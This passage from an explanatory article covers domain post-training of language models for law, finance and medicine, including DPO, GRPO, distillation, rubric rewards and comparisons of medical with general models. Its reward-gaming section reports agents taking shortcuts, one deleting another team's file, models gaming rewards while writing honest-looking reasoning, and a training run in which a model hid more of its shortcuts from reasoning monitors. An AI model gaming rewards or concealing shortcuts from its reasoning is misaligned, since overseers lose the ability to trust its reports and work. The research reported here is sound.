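1. A critic model reads the document and restates it as a structured argument about the question, with citations.
2. The model in training, working from the question alone, plans how to approach it without answering.
3. The critic checks the reasoning so far against the answer key and gives one hint. It can tell the model to carry on, add a missing point, correct a mistake or stop.
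4. The model extends its reasoning, and the critic checks it again. This repeats until the critic ends the loop or the rounds run out.
5. The model writes a final answer from the question and its own reasoning.

In the buyer's case, the document might be a practice note on notice clauses. If the model began by counting thirty days from 1 March, the critic could suggest checking how the contract requires notice to arrive. The model would then have to find clause 18 and work out the consequence. Because the model writes the reasoning itself, the text stays close to what the model already tends to produce, which should limit forgetting.

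Stronger models and the model in training also answer each question without the document. A judge with the document then compares the candidate answers and picks one as chosen and one as rejected. This lets the judge reject a confident answer with a subtle legal error, but the label is reliable only if the document is. Chen and colleagues point out, in discussing legal research, that a sound document can still be wrong for a particular question, for instance because a later ruling has superseded it. Labels based on a superseded document would train the model to prefer outdated law.

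Court opinions allow another approach because they share a structure. A model extracts the facts, legal issues and rules from an opinion and records how they connect. In one example, prosecutors had allegedly directed a police investigation before any indictment, and the issue was whether they had qualified immunity, which shields officials from some lawsuits. The chosen answer lists the three rules that the opinion connects to that issue or its facts. The rejected answer lists two rules from the same opinion about the liability of other parties, such as a municipality. Both answers sound relevant, so the model being trained has to learn which rules apply. An extraction error would produce a wrong label.

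The remaining pairs are meant to restore general skills, such as mathematics, science and other languages. Several open models answer each prompt, and a judge from a different model family compares the answers two at a time. The answer with the most wins is chosen. The rejected answer is the runner-up, or the answer from the model being trained if that ranked third or lower.

### Correcting one step at a time

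A long calculation can go wrong at one step, and a label on the whole answer does not show which. *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in finance. Its framework, FinDaP, trains an instruction-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama model first on documents and example answers together, and then on about 32,000 preference prompts from preparation material for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams.

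Some of the pairs contain a complete correct solution and a complete wrong one. For others, a language model compares a wrong solution with a reference answer, finds the first mistaken step and writes a replacement. Suppose a question asks for the earnings per share of a company that earns $12 million, pays $2 million in preferred dividends and has 4 million common shares. A solution correctly states that earnings per share measures profit per common share, but then divides 12 by 4 to get $3, without first subtracting the preferred dividends. The training prompt contains the question, the correct opening and the words "What is the next step?" The chosen answer is (12 − 2)/4 = $2.50, and the rejected answer is the original division.

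The corrections came from a model rather than a financial analyst. When the books had no answer to an exercise, Ke and colleagues used GPT-4o's answer as the reference, so its mistakes could end up in the labels. They also added an SFT term to the DPO loss, as Thomson's developers did.

On 90 questions based on the hardest CFA exam, the starting model got 31 right. Training on documents and examples raised that to 32, and preference training then raised it to 50. On 1,030 easier exam questions, preference training raised the score from 62.3 to 66.3 per cent. The training data was also exam material, so these tests favour the method, but the difference between the stages is large.

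Accuracy fell sharply on some other tasks, from 96.4 to 40.8 per cent on identifying companies in financial distress, from 98.5 to 41.5 on travel insurance claims and from 86.6 to 35.1 on another set of insurance claims. Ke and colleagues suggest that these tasks are easy and that explicit reasoning makes the model worse at them. The earlier scores may also have overstated the model's skill. If very few of the companies failed, a model that always predicted survival would score above 90 per cent. Either way, a bank that looked only at exam results would miss the drop.

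Other financial projects get their labels with less work or use them differently. For sentiment analysis, which classifies the tone of financial text, *FinDPO* (2025) builds preference pairs from the correct labels and the model's own predictions. This needs no new human comparisons but works only where correct labels already exist. *Fin-PRM* (2025) labels each step of a financial solution, and the solution as a whole, as sound or unsound, then uses these labels to train a reward model that scores both.

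### When experts disagree

The Bradley–Terry model can represent how much experts disagree. If 60 of 100 lawyers prefer answer A, the matching reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But a dataset with one label per pair records a close call the same way as a unanimous one. The loss on a single label keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so it does not stop the predicted preference from rising past 60 per cent.

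Ordinary readers often disagree about which reply is better. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, asked volunteers which of two replies to an engineering or cooking question was more helpful. Leaving out ties, pairs of volunteers agreed 69 per cent of the time on engineering and 77 per cent on cooking. Corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures were only 0.25 and 0.30. The volunteers did not need expertise in either field, so these figures do not show how often experts would disagree.

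Thomson's developers have published a guide to working with specialists that explains how to handle disagreement but doesn't report how often it occurs. Chen and colleagues recommend matching experts to narrow specialities, because a tax expert may not be able to judge a question about securities. The experts first label five to ten difficult cases independently, discuss their differences and revise the instructions. They then label the full set without further discussion, and only the disputed cases go back for review. A neutral expert settles any deadlock. The labels serve mainly to check whether model judges agree with people.

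Some disagreement comes from bad instructions. Chen and colleagues cite a review of human-evaluation guidelines from major language-processing conferences, which found at least one flaw, such as an undefined term or a missing edge case, in 77 per cent of them. Better instructions can fix those flaws, but they cannot settle a real difference of professional judgement, such as whether the buyer should send a new notice at once or try to negotiate first. In those cases, a reconciled label records only one view and does not show the model that the question was open.

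### What Thomson's first preference stage changed

Thomson goes through two DPO stages, a broad one and a later one for research agents. Chen and colleagues used an automated search to set the proportions of the datasets in the broad stage. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on trial mixtures, used the results to predict which other mixtures were worth trying, and finished the search on the 397-billion-parameter model. The best mixture for the small model would have done worse on the large one than a mixture chosen by hand, so developers who tune their data only on a small model may choose a poor mixture for a larger one.

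The changes below are percentages of the model's score just before this stage, so a score of 80 that rises by 5.6 per cent becomes about 84.5.

| Area | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised work | Summarisation +5.6%, reasoning +4.7%, document processing +3.0%, tax questions +0.7% | None among the eight areas tested |
| General skills | Other languages +9.1%, reasoning +5.1%, following instructions +2.7% | Writing −3.3%, coding −2.9%, general agent tasks −2.1%, mathematics −2.0% |

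All the losses are below the 5 per cent that CapTrack counts as moderate forgetting. Some of the gains are probably recovered skill, because the baseline model had already been through continued pre-training and merging. On a separate set of multilingual tests, the finished Thomson scores 78.4, against 77.6 for the original Qwen model. It still trails Qwen in coding, at 39.9 against 43.9. This is probably a good trade for a law firm, but less so if the model has to write software.

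### Moving to a domain without preference labels

A firm may have preference labels for one kind of work and want to use the model for another. The main experiments by Karouzos and colleagues test this situation. They start from base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, so that earlier post-training does not affect the results. In the summarisation test, the models learn from human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then summarise news articles. The news data includes human-written summaries but no preferences.

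There are four main training settings:

- **Source only:** SFT and preference training both use Reddit data.
- **Mixed SFT:** SFT uses Reddit and news summaries, and preference training uses Reddit.
- **Target SFT:** SFT uses news summaries, and preference training uses Reddit.
- **Teacher labels:** a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarises the news articles. The researchers mark its summaries as better than the human ones and use them for both stages.

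A judge model compares each summary with a human-written one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the Llama model won. PPO and GRPO are RL algorithms, and here a reward model provides their scores.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT, source only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| SFT and DPO, source only | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| SFT and PPO, source only | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
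| SFT and GRPO, source only | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| SFT, teacher labels | 95.7 | 83.4 | 12.3 |
| SFT and DPO, teacher labels | 95.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |

DPO and GRPO do almost equally well on news, but DPO does far better on Reddit, the source domain. The gap between its Reddit and news results is about eight times GRPO's, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this that DPO specialises too much in its source domain. However, most of DPO's gap was there before any training, because the base model was already 29 points better on Reddit than on news. SFT and DPO together added 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news.

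The results for OLMo are stronger evidence of over-specialisation. The base model did about equally well on Reddit and news text, with a gap of 2.6 points. After mixed SFT and DPO on Reddit preferences, it won 87.8 per cent of comparisons on Reddit and 66.9 per cent on news, a gap of 20.9 points. With target SFT instead of mixed SFT, the gap grew to 30.6 points, even though the model had trained on news summaries before DPO.

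Data from the new domain helped more than a change of algorithm. After DPO, the Llama model scored 62.9 on news when the teacher had written Reddit summaries and 78.5 when it had written news summaries. The quality of the teacher therefore explains only a small part of the gain. With a tenth of the teacher's news data, the score was 77.1, nearly as high as with all of it. Imitation alone did better still, and adding DPO to it lowered the news score by five points.

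These high scores call for some caution because the judge strongly favours the teacher's writing. In a check of the training pairs, it chose the teacher's news summary over the human one 96.5 per cent of the time, so a model that copies the teacher will score well.

A judge can also miss a drop in quality, as the cooking questions show. Models trained on engineers' preferences seemed to do as well on cooking as on engineering, but one of them explained why vegetables go under a roasting turkey mostly in terms of fat, smoke and the risk of fire. When the researchers told the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the win rate of the source-only DPO model fell from 61.5 to 57.6 per cent, while the win rate of the model with teacher labels rose from 75.5 to 79.0 per cent. A lawyer might notice the same problem in a tax memo from a model trained on contract lawyers' preferences,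 if the memo gave usable advice but approached the question as a contract lawyer would.

### The cost in variety

Preference training also makes a model's answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues had the Llama model write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles and measured how much the summaries of each article differed in meaning. A score of zero would mean that all 16 had the same meaning.

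| Method | Source only | Teacher labels |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |

With Reddit preferences, DPO roughly halved the variety left by SFT, and PPO reduced it slightly more. With teacher labels, SFT and DPO produced almost no variety, while the RL methods kept some. The models had learned the teacher's habits along with its skill. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began with "The article discusses" and continued in the same pattern. Templates like this appeared in about 10 per cent of summaries from models trained on teacher labels, close to the teacher's own rate, but in only 0.2 per cent of human summaries. Each summary was fluent on its own, so a judge that compared one answer at a time could not detect the repetition.

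Uniform answers may suit a firm that wants a fixed report format, but they are a problem for brainstorming legal arguments and for any later RL, which needs varied attempts to choose between. Chen and colleagues checked for a loss of variety after both of Thomson's DPO stages by sampling up to eight answers to each unseen prompt and keeping the best score. The trained model beat its earlier version at every number of samples, so even a single attempt had become more reliable. Its best score also kept rising with more samples, which means there were still better answers for RL to find.

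## Training on checkable answers and rubrics

RL on checkable answers or rubrics needs no preference pairs, but it does need a score for every attempt the model makes.

### Scores from a program

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *RedOne 2.0*, describe a model built for the social network Xiaohongshu. Its training data covers more than 75 tasks, and four kinds of check supply the rewards:

- **Exact match:** a classification or multiple-choice answer earns 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise.
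- **Metric:** a translation can be good in many ways, so a standard formula compares it with a reference and gives a graded score.
- **Execution:** a program runs generated code in an isolated environment and compares the result with the expected one.
- **Pattern:** a program checks that the output follows the requested format, whatever its content.

Each check covers only part of what a user wants. In the buyer's case, a program can confirm that a reply concludes "no" and cites clause 18, but it would also give full marks to a reply that reached that conclusion by bad reasoning.

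### Comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to learn from these scores. Some other RL algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well the model should do on each prompt. GRPO uses the model's own average instead. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, a program scores them, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

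advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight replies to the buyer and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

- Each correct reply: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- Each wrong reply: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training makes every token in the correct replies more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. GRPO doesn't identify which sentence made a reply correct, so a pointless paragraph on governing law is reinforced as much as the sentence about clause 18. Similar paragraphs will also appear in wrong replies, so the effects partly cancel.

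Rare results have the most influence. Once the model gets seven of its eight replies right, each correct reply receives +0.38 and the wrong one receives −2.65.

If all eight replies are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so the numerator is zero for every reply and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all eight are wrong. Zhao and colleagues use DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves such groups out of training.

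Prompts therefore need to be the right difficulty. A model that succeeds on a prompt once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight attempts about 92 per cent of the time, so most of the computation used on that prompt is wasted. If the model succeeds half the time, all eight will have the same outcome less than 1 per cent of the time.

Eight answers provide little evidence, so GRPO limits each update. It divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. If the upper limit on this ratio is 1.2 and a token in a correct answer started at a probability of 0.30, raising its probability above 0.36 does not improve the training objective any further. DAPO lets developers set different limits for increases and decreases.

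### Expert labels as checkable answers

Once an expert has recorded a judgement as a label, a model's answer can be checked against it. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used such labels in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, at AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater. They worked with Thinking Machines Lab and ran the experiments on its training platform, Tinker.

They chose six tasks that investors do every day:

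1. Decide whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional.
2. Decide whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates.
3. Decide whether a research document helps answer an investor's question.
4. Decide whether a research document is all recurring boilerplate or also has new analysis, and find the last page of that analysis.
5. Find where the boilerplate begins in a document.
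6. Find where the boilerplate begins in an email.

Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain their decisions. In one example, an article about shares falling after a threat of new tariffs on China was relevant to US markets, but one about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland was not.

The researchers first tested leading commercial models with a plain statement of each task, then with expert-written instructions. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, measured against the investors' own labels.

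| Model | Plain prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 47.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.5 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6 | 78.0 |

The experts also changed some of the questions. News of a small company's stock market listing is relevant to finance but of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies. Sorting articles into "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" and "irrelevant" worked better than a yes-or-no choice. Automatic prompt optimisation brought no further improvement. Every model stayed below the 80 per cent that investors wanted before they would rely on a system.

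The researchers next needed accurate labels. Outside vendors had used people without investment expertise to label the training documents, and many of the labels were wrong. To save the experts' time, the researchers trained a model on these labels and then tested it on the same documents. Where the model's answer differed from the label, the case was either hard or mislabelled, so they sent it to an expert. This method would miss mistakes that the labellers made consistently, because the model would learn to reproduce them.

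They then trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, with GRPO. Accuracy rose a lot but stayed under 80 per cent until they made three changes. The first was to draw each batch from a single task and rotate through the tasks, which improved accuracy by 12.1 per cent over mixing tasks within a batch. The second was a different loss, with separate limits on upward and downward updates, which improved it by 10.1 per cent. The third was on-policy distillation.

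### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the student imitates text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given each token. AfterQuery, a training-data company, describes the training signal as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

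Suppose the student begins its reply to the buyer with "Yes", a word it gave a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, and training makes the word less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is +0.47. The student gets a signal like this for every token, instead of a single right-or-wrong reward for the whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that the method matched RL on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute.

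The teacher is often a larger model, but Su and colleagues used the best earlier version of the model they were training. Every 20 steps, the current checkpoint became the teacher if its accuracy on validation data had reached a new high. Training still rewarded the model for correct labels but also penalised it for drifting from the teacher. The penalty works like the KL term in preference training, except that the reference model improves over time. Updating the teacher in this way raised accuracy by 3.1 per cent compared with keeping the untrained model as the teacher.

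The same lab later put distillation before RL. In an experiment limited to training very few parameters, Bridgewater AIA Labs (2026) found that right-or-wrong rewards alone were often too sparse to train the model well.

### How much the financial model gained

Bridgewater AIA Labs reports that the finished model averaged 84.7 per cent on the six tasks, against 78.2 for the best commercial model. It made 29.8 per cent fewer mistakes and cost 13.8 times less to run per task. The researchers tested it on documents they had held out of training.

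This result warrants caution because, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out, the numbers come from an internal evaluation and both firms have a commercial interest in the outcome. The commercial models had only the experts' instructions, while Qwen had also trained on labelled examples, so the comparison reflects the value of those examples more than the quality of the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

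Written instructions also raised GPT 5.5's score by about 30 points, far more than the 6.5 points by which the trained model then beat it. A firm with a similar task should probably have its experts improve the prompt before paying for training.

### Putting reinforcement learning first

The Bridgewater recipe had no separate SFT stage. RedOne 2.0 has one between two rounds of RL. Zhao and colleagues relied mainly on SFT for their earlier model and found that gains on the trained tasks often came with losses on other tasks, especially in small models.

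The new sequence has three stages:

1. **Exploration:** RL on about 750,000 social-network examples and 50,000 general ones gives the model a first adaptation. Tests then reveal which tasks it still fails.
2. **Repair:** SFT on 1.7 million examples, drawn from the tasks that went badly, teaches what RL could not. Another 100,000 general examples protect older skills.
3. **Refinement:** RL on about 400,000 examples, weighted towards difficult ones, smooths out the results. Just over half include written reasoning.

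For the general examples in the repair stage, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a judge model picks the best as the training target. These targets are close to what the model already tends to write, which should reduce forgetting for the reasons Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments suggested.

The four-billion-parameter version scored 8.74 points above its starting model on average. It beat the older seven-billion-parameter RedOne by 2.41 points with less than half the training data. The two models differ in more than the order of their training, so how much the order contributed is unclear from this comparison. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as prioritising RL, but about 60 per cent of the examples are still for SFT.

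### Whether the gains reach other fields

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested in two ways whether training a model on mathematics, where answers are easy to check, also improves it in fields such as law. One was an observational study that compared 18 published RL models with the models they had started from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy fields such as law, medicine and finance. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the fields each model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points in the others.

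Eight of the 18 models got worse in their own field. The first average, which measures the change there, depends heavily on two coding models from the same family that gained 30 and 25 points. Without them, it is slightly below zero. The published models also differ in their data, algorithms and starting models, so the study could not isolate the effect of RL.

Hu and colleagues therefore ran an interventional study. They used GRPO to train one 1.5-billion-parameter model three separate times, each time on 40,000 problems from a single field and with the same settings.

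| Training field | Effect in that field | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Up 3.13 points | Better at code, worse at knowledge tasks; down 1.81 points overall |
| Code | Significant gain | Significant loss on knowledge tasks |
| Knowledge | Significant loss | Significant gain in mathematics, no clear loss in code |

Their explanation is that mathematics and code share a step-by-step structure, whereas legal, medical and financial questions each need a different kind of reasoning. This would explain why the model trained on knowledge questions got worse at them.

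However, some of the knowledge scores are suspiciously low. One financial model in the observational study fell from 3.26 to 1.28 per cent on PubMedQA. The answers on that benchmark are "yes", "no" or "maybe", so random guessing would score about a third. Scores this low probably mean that the grader could not find an answer in the expected format, so part of the measured loss may have little to do with medical reasoning.

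Training on mathematics does not always lower performance in other fields. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere. The gap between these gains was still about five points, as it was with the original model and with DAPO in place of GRPO. With longer training, the gap widened and then levelled off. A law firm will therefore probably need legal questions in its RL data, and should test any reasoning model on legal work before assuming that its mathematical skill carries over.

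### Rubrics for open-ended answers

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extend RL to open-ended work by giving each prompt its own rubric. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

With a single criterion that a program can check, this reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward.

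One medical question in the training data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis (a dangerous excess of acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, a unit of chemical amount. The dataset's reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly can cause harm.

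The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
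| Shows the arithmetic, then adjusts for safety | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Recognises that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Weight earned, out of 5.3** | | **2.0** | **3.6** |
| **Reward** | | **0.38** | **0.68** |

The ranking is right, but Answer A still scores 0.38 even though it recommends five times the reference dose. GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group, so if the rest of the group scored lower, training would make Answer A more likely. A developer could avoid this by giving no reward to an answer that fails a safety criterion.

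Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights. They compared several kinds of reward on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,500 of the prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

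| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| RL, judge's rating alone | 23.9 |
| RL, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| RL, model-written rubric without a reference | 32.0 |
| RL, clinicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| RL, model-written rubric based on a reference | 35.9 |

Rubrics that a model wrote from a good reference answer did about as well as those written by clinicians. This could reduce costs, because an expert may only need to supply or approve one answer per question. The choice of the criteria's weights mattered less than expected. In a related test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, and removing the criteria for common mistakes made no difference.

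GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so the trained models may partly have learned what this particular judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a better check because its answers are fixed. The best rubric method scored 7 per cent higher there, in relative terms, than the method using the judge's rating alone, compared with up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench.

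The science training data also contains an example of how rubrics go wrong. One question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and the reference answer is "ethanol", which a program could check. The rubric usefully adds credit for explaining that ethanol is polar and benzene is not. But part of the question is about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and the model that wrote the rubric made explaining "immulcifiers" an important criterion. An answer that pointed out the mistake could lose marks.

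Rubrics can also supplement a program's check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards outperformed using either alone. It also covers rubrics for mathematics that penalise false steps that lead to the right answer.

### Reward gaming

RL reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that exploit a flaw in the scoring. Exploiting such a flaw is called *reward gaming* or reward hacking. If every notice dispute in the training data is decided by a clause that excludes email, a model can score full marks by always answering "no" and citing the notice clause. With a medical rubric, it might add a warning to every answer because the judge gives credit for warnings.

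Reward gaming is still common in some models. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios designed to tempt agents into shortcuts. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task 0.8 per cent of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 per cent of the time. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

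The most direct remedy is to fix the reward. For the notice disputes, a developer can add contracts that allow email, so that always answering "no" no longer scores well. Experts can check a sample of high-scoring answers for tricks, and developers can use a second judge, not used in training, to test whether the model has only learned what the first judge rewards.

The KL penalty used in preference training may also help, but it can make a model's reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models that consistently gamed their rewards during RL. With a KL penalty, the models learned to game the task while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt to solve it. This may be because honest-looking reasoning is closer to what the starting model would have written, so the penalty for it is smaller.

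Developers also read a model's written reasoning to catch shortcuts, and may be tempted to penalise any they find. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

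During training, terms associated with reward gaming became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of gaming in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

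Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can still use the reasoning to find and fix a faulty reward. But even at the start of the run, the model left more than a tenth of its shortcuts out of its reasoning, so someone also has to check the finished work.

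## How specialised models compare with general ones

A hospital or law firm considering training its own model can compare that model with several general ones and learn something different from each comparison.

- **The starting model.** This comparison measures what the extra training changed. It is fair only if both models get equally good prompts and the same tools.
- **A newer general model of about the same size.** Specialisation takes months, and other developers keep releasing better general models that run on the same hardware. This comparison shows whether the firm could simply have waited.
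- **The best general model available.** This matters most to a firm that can send its data to an outside provider and mainly wants good answers.

A specialised model can easily beat its starting model and still lose to the other two, so a claim that it "outperforms general models" means little until the developer says which ones.

### The 2024 tests of medical models

When a strong open model was released in the early 2020s, a medical version usually followed, made by continued pre-training on biomedical text. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested whether this training helped. They compared seven medical language models with the exact models they were trained from, using multiple-choice questions from 13 datasets. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

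With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model did significantly better than its general starting model in 12.1 per cent of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2 per cent. The rest showed no statistically significant difference. Only BioMistral-7B did better more often than worse both with and without worked examples, and its scores were still low. Two medical models that also accept images did no better than their starting models.

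A likely reason is that the starting models had already been trained on the same material. Nearly all the medical models were trained mainly on PubMed, a public database of biomedical papers, and open datasets for general pre-training often include PubMed too.

The answer format explains part of the high loss rate. In the main test the models wrote their answers freely, and an ambiguous answer counted as wrong. When Jeong and colleagues forced the models to choose one of the answer letters, losses fell from 38.2 to 14.7 per cent. Much of the damage was therefore to the models' ability to give a clear answer, which fits the loss of instruction-following that Chen and colleagues saw after continued pre-training. Wins stayed at about 11 per cent in both formats, so there was still little sign of added medical knowledge.

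A longer follow-up study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), tested ten medical language models and added eight datasets based on clinical notes, which are closer to a hospital's daily work than exam questions are. On the notes, again with three worked examples, the medical models won 26.7 per cent of the comparisons and lost 56.7 per cent.

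They also tested the claim that a medical model is a better starting point for further training. After they fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same tasks, the medical versions did better by an average of 1.6 per cent on knowledge questions but had no significant advantage on clinical notes.

### How a one-sided prompt inflates the gain

Developers of these medical models often reported clear improvements. Jeong and colleagues reviewed nine of the original projects and found that six compared the medical model with its starting model. None tested whether the difference was statistically significant, and most ignored the effect of the prompt.

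A model's score can change with how the question is laid out or which worked examples the prompt includes, and the best prompt for one model is often a poor one for another. Suppose a medical model scores 58 per cent with prompt A and 64 per cent with prompt B, while the general model it was trained from scores 64 with A and 58 with B. The two models tie when each uses its best prompt. A developer who tunes the prompt only for the medical model will use B for both and report a gain of six points.

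Jeong and colleagues tried up to 110 combinations of format and examples for each model on each dataset. They chose the best combination using one set of questions and measured the final score on another.

Small test sets also make comparisons unreliable. A score of 60 per cent on 500 questions has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a lead of one or two points may be luck. The researchers therefore redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the two models' scores each time. They counted a win for the medical model only if the middle 95 per cent of those differences lay entirely above zero.

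In the 2024 study, the researchers also compared the models without these safeguards. When they tuned the prompt only for the medical model and counted any lead as a win, the medical models' win rate in the tests without worked examples rose from 9.4 to 70.5 per cent. Part of that rise comes from counting any lead as a win, which leaves almost no ties, so two equally good models would each win about half the time. The 70.5 per cent should therefore be compared with about 50, which still leaves a large bias in favour of the medical models.

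### Newer medical models

Medical models have improved since then. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, including exam questions, dose and risk calculations, error correction in clinical notes and conversations with patients. Nineteen of the benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and model judges score the open-ended ones.

Each model's overall result is a win rate, which summarises how it does against the other models across the benchmarks. A rise of 0.05 in the win rate is therefore not a rise of five points in accuracy.

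Most medical models beat their starting models on the checkable tasks. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open Gemma model, had a win rate of 0.378 at four billion parameters, against 0.321 for Gemma. At 27 billion parameters, the figures were 0.502 and 0.461. The evidence for AntAngelMed, which has 100 billion parameters, is less clear. The paper's text reports a rise from 0.517 to 0.552, but one of its tables gives 0.487 and 0.489, which would mean almost no gain.

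Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, shows how much the choice of opponent matters.

| Model | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 | 0.476 |
| Its starting model, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | Not tested |
| A newer general model of similar size, Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| The best general model tested | 0.663 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | 0.639 (GPT-5.2) |

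Baichuan-M2 clearly beats the Qwen2.5 model it was trained from, but the comparison is not quite fair because only Baichuan-M2 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Warner and colleagues found that reasoning training usually raises medical scores by itself. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model that also reasons but has no special medical training, does slightly better than Baichuan-M2 on checkable tasks, so a hospital that only needed answers to such questions could have waited for it.

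The medical model does better on the open-ended tasks. Its successor, Baichuan-M3, shows the same pattern when compared with its own starting model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower on checkable tasks (0.598 against 0.603) but higher on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). Medical post-training may have improved how these models write and organise answers more than it added to the facts they know. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M3 also beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but not GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. All four general models now have stronger successors.

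### Looking facts up instead

Retrieval is an alternative to training a model on medical data. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared the two approaches. It tested the four-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and MedGemma, each with and without retrieved passages, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

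| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

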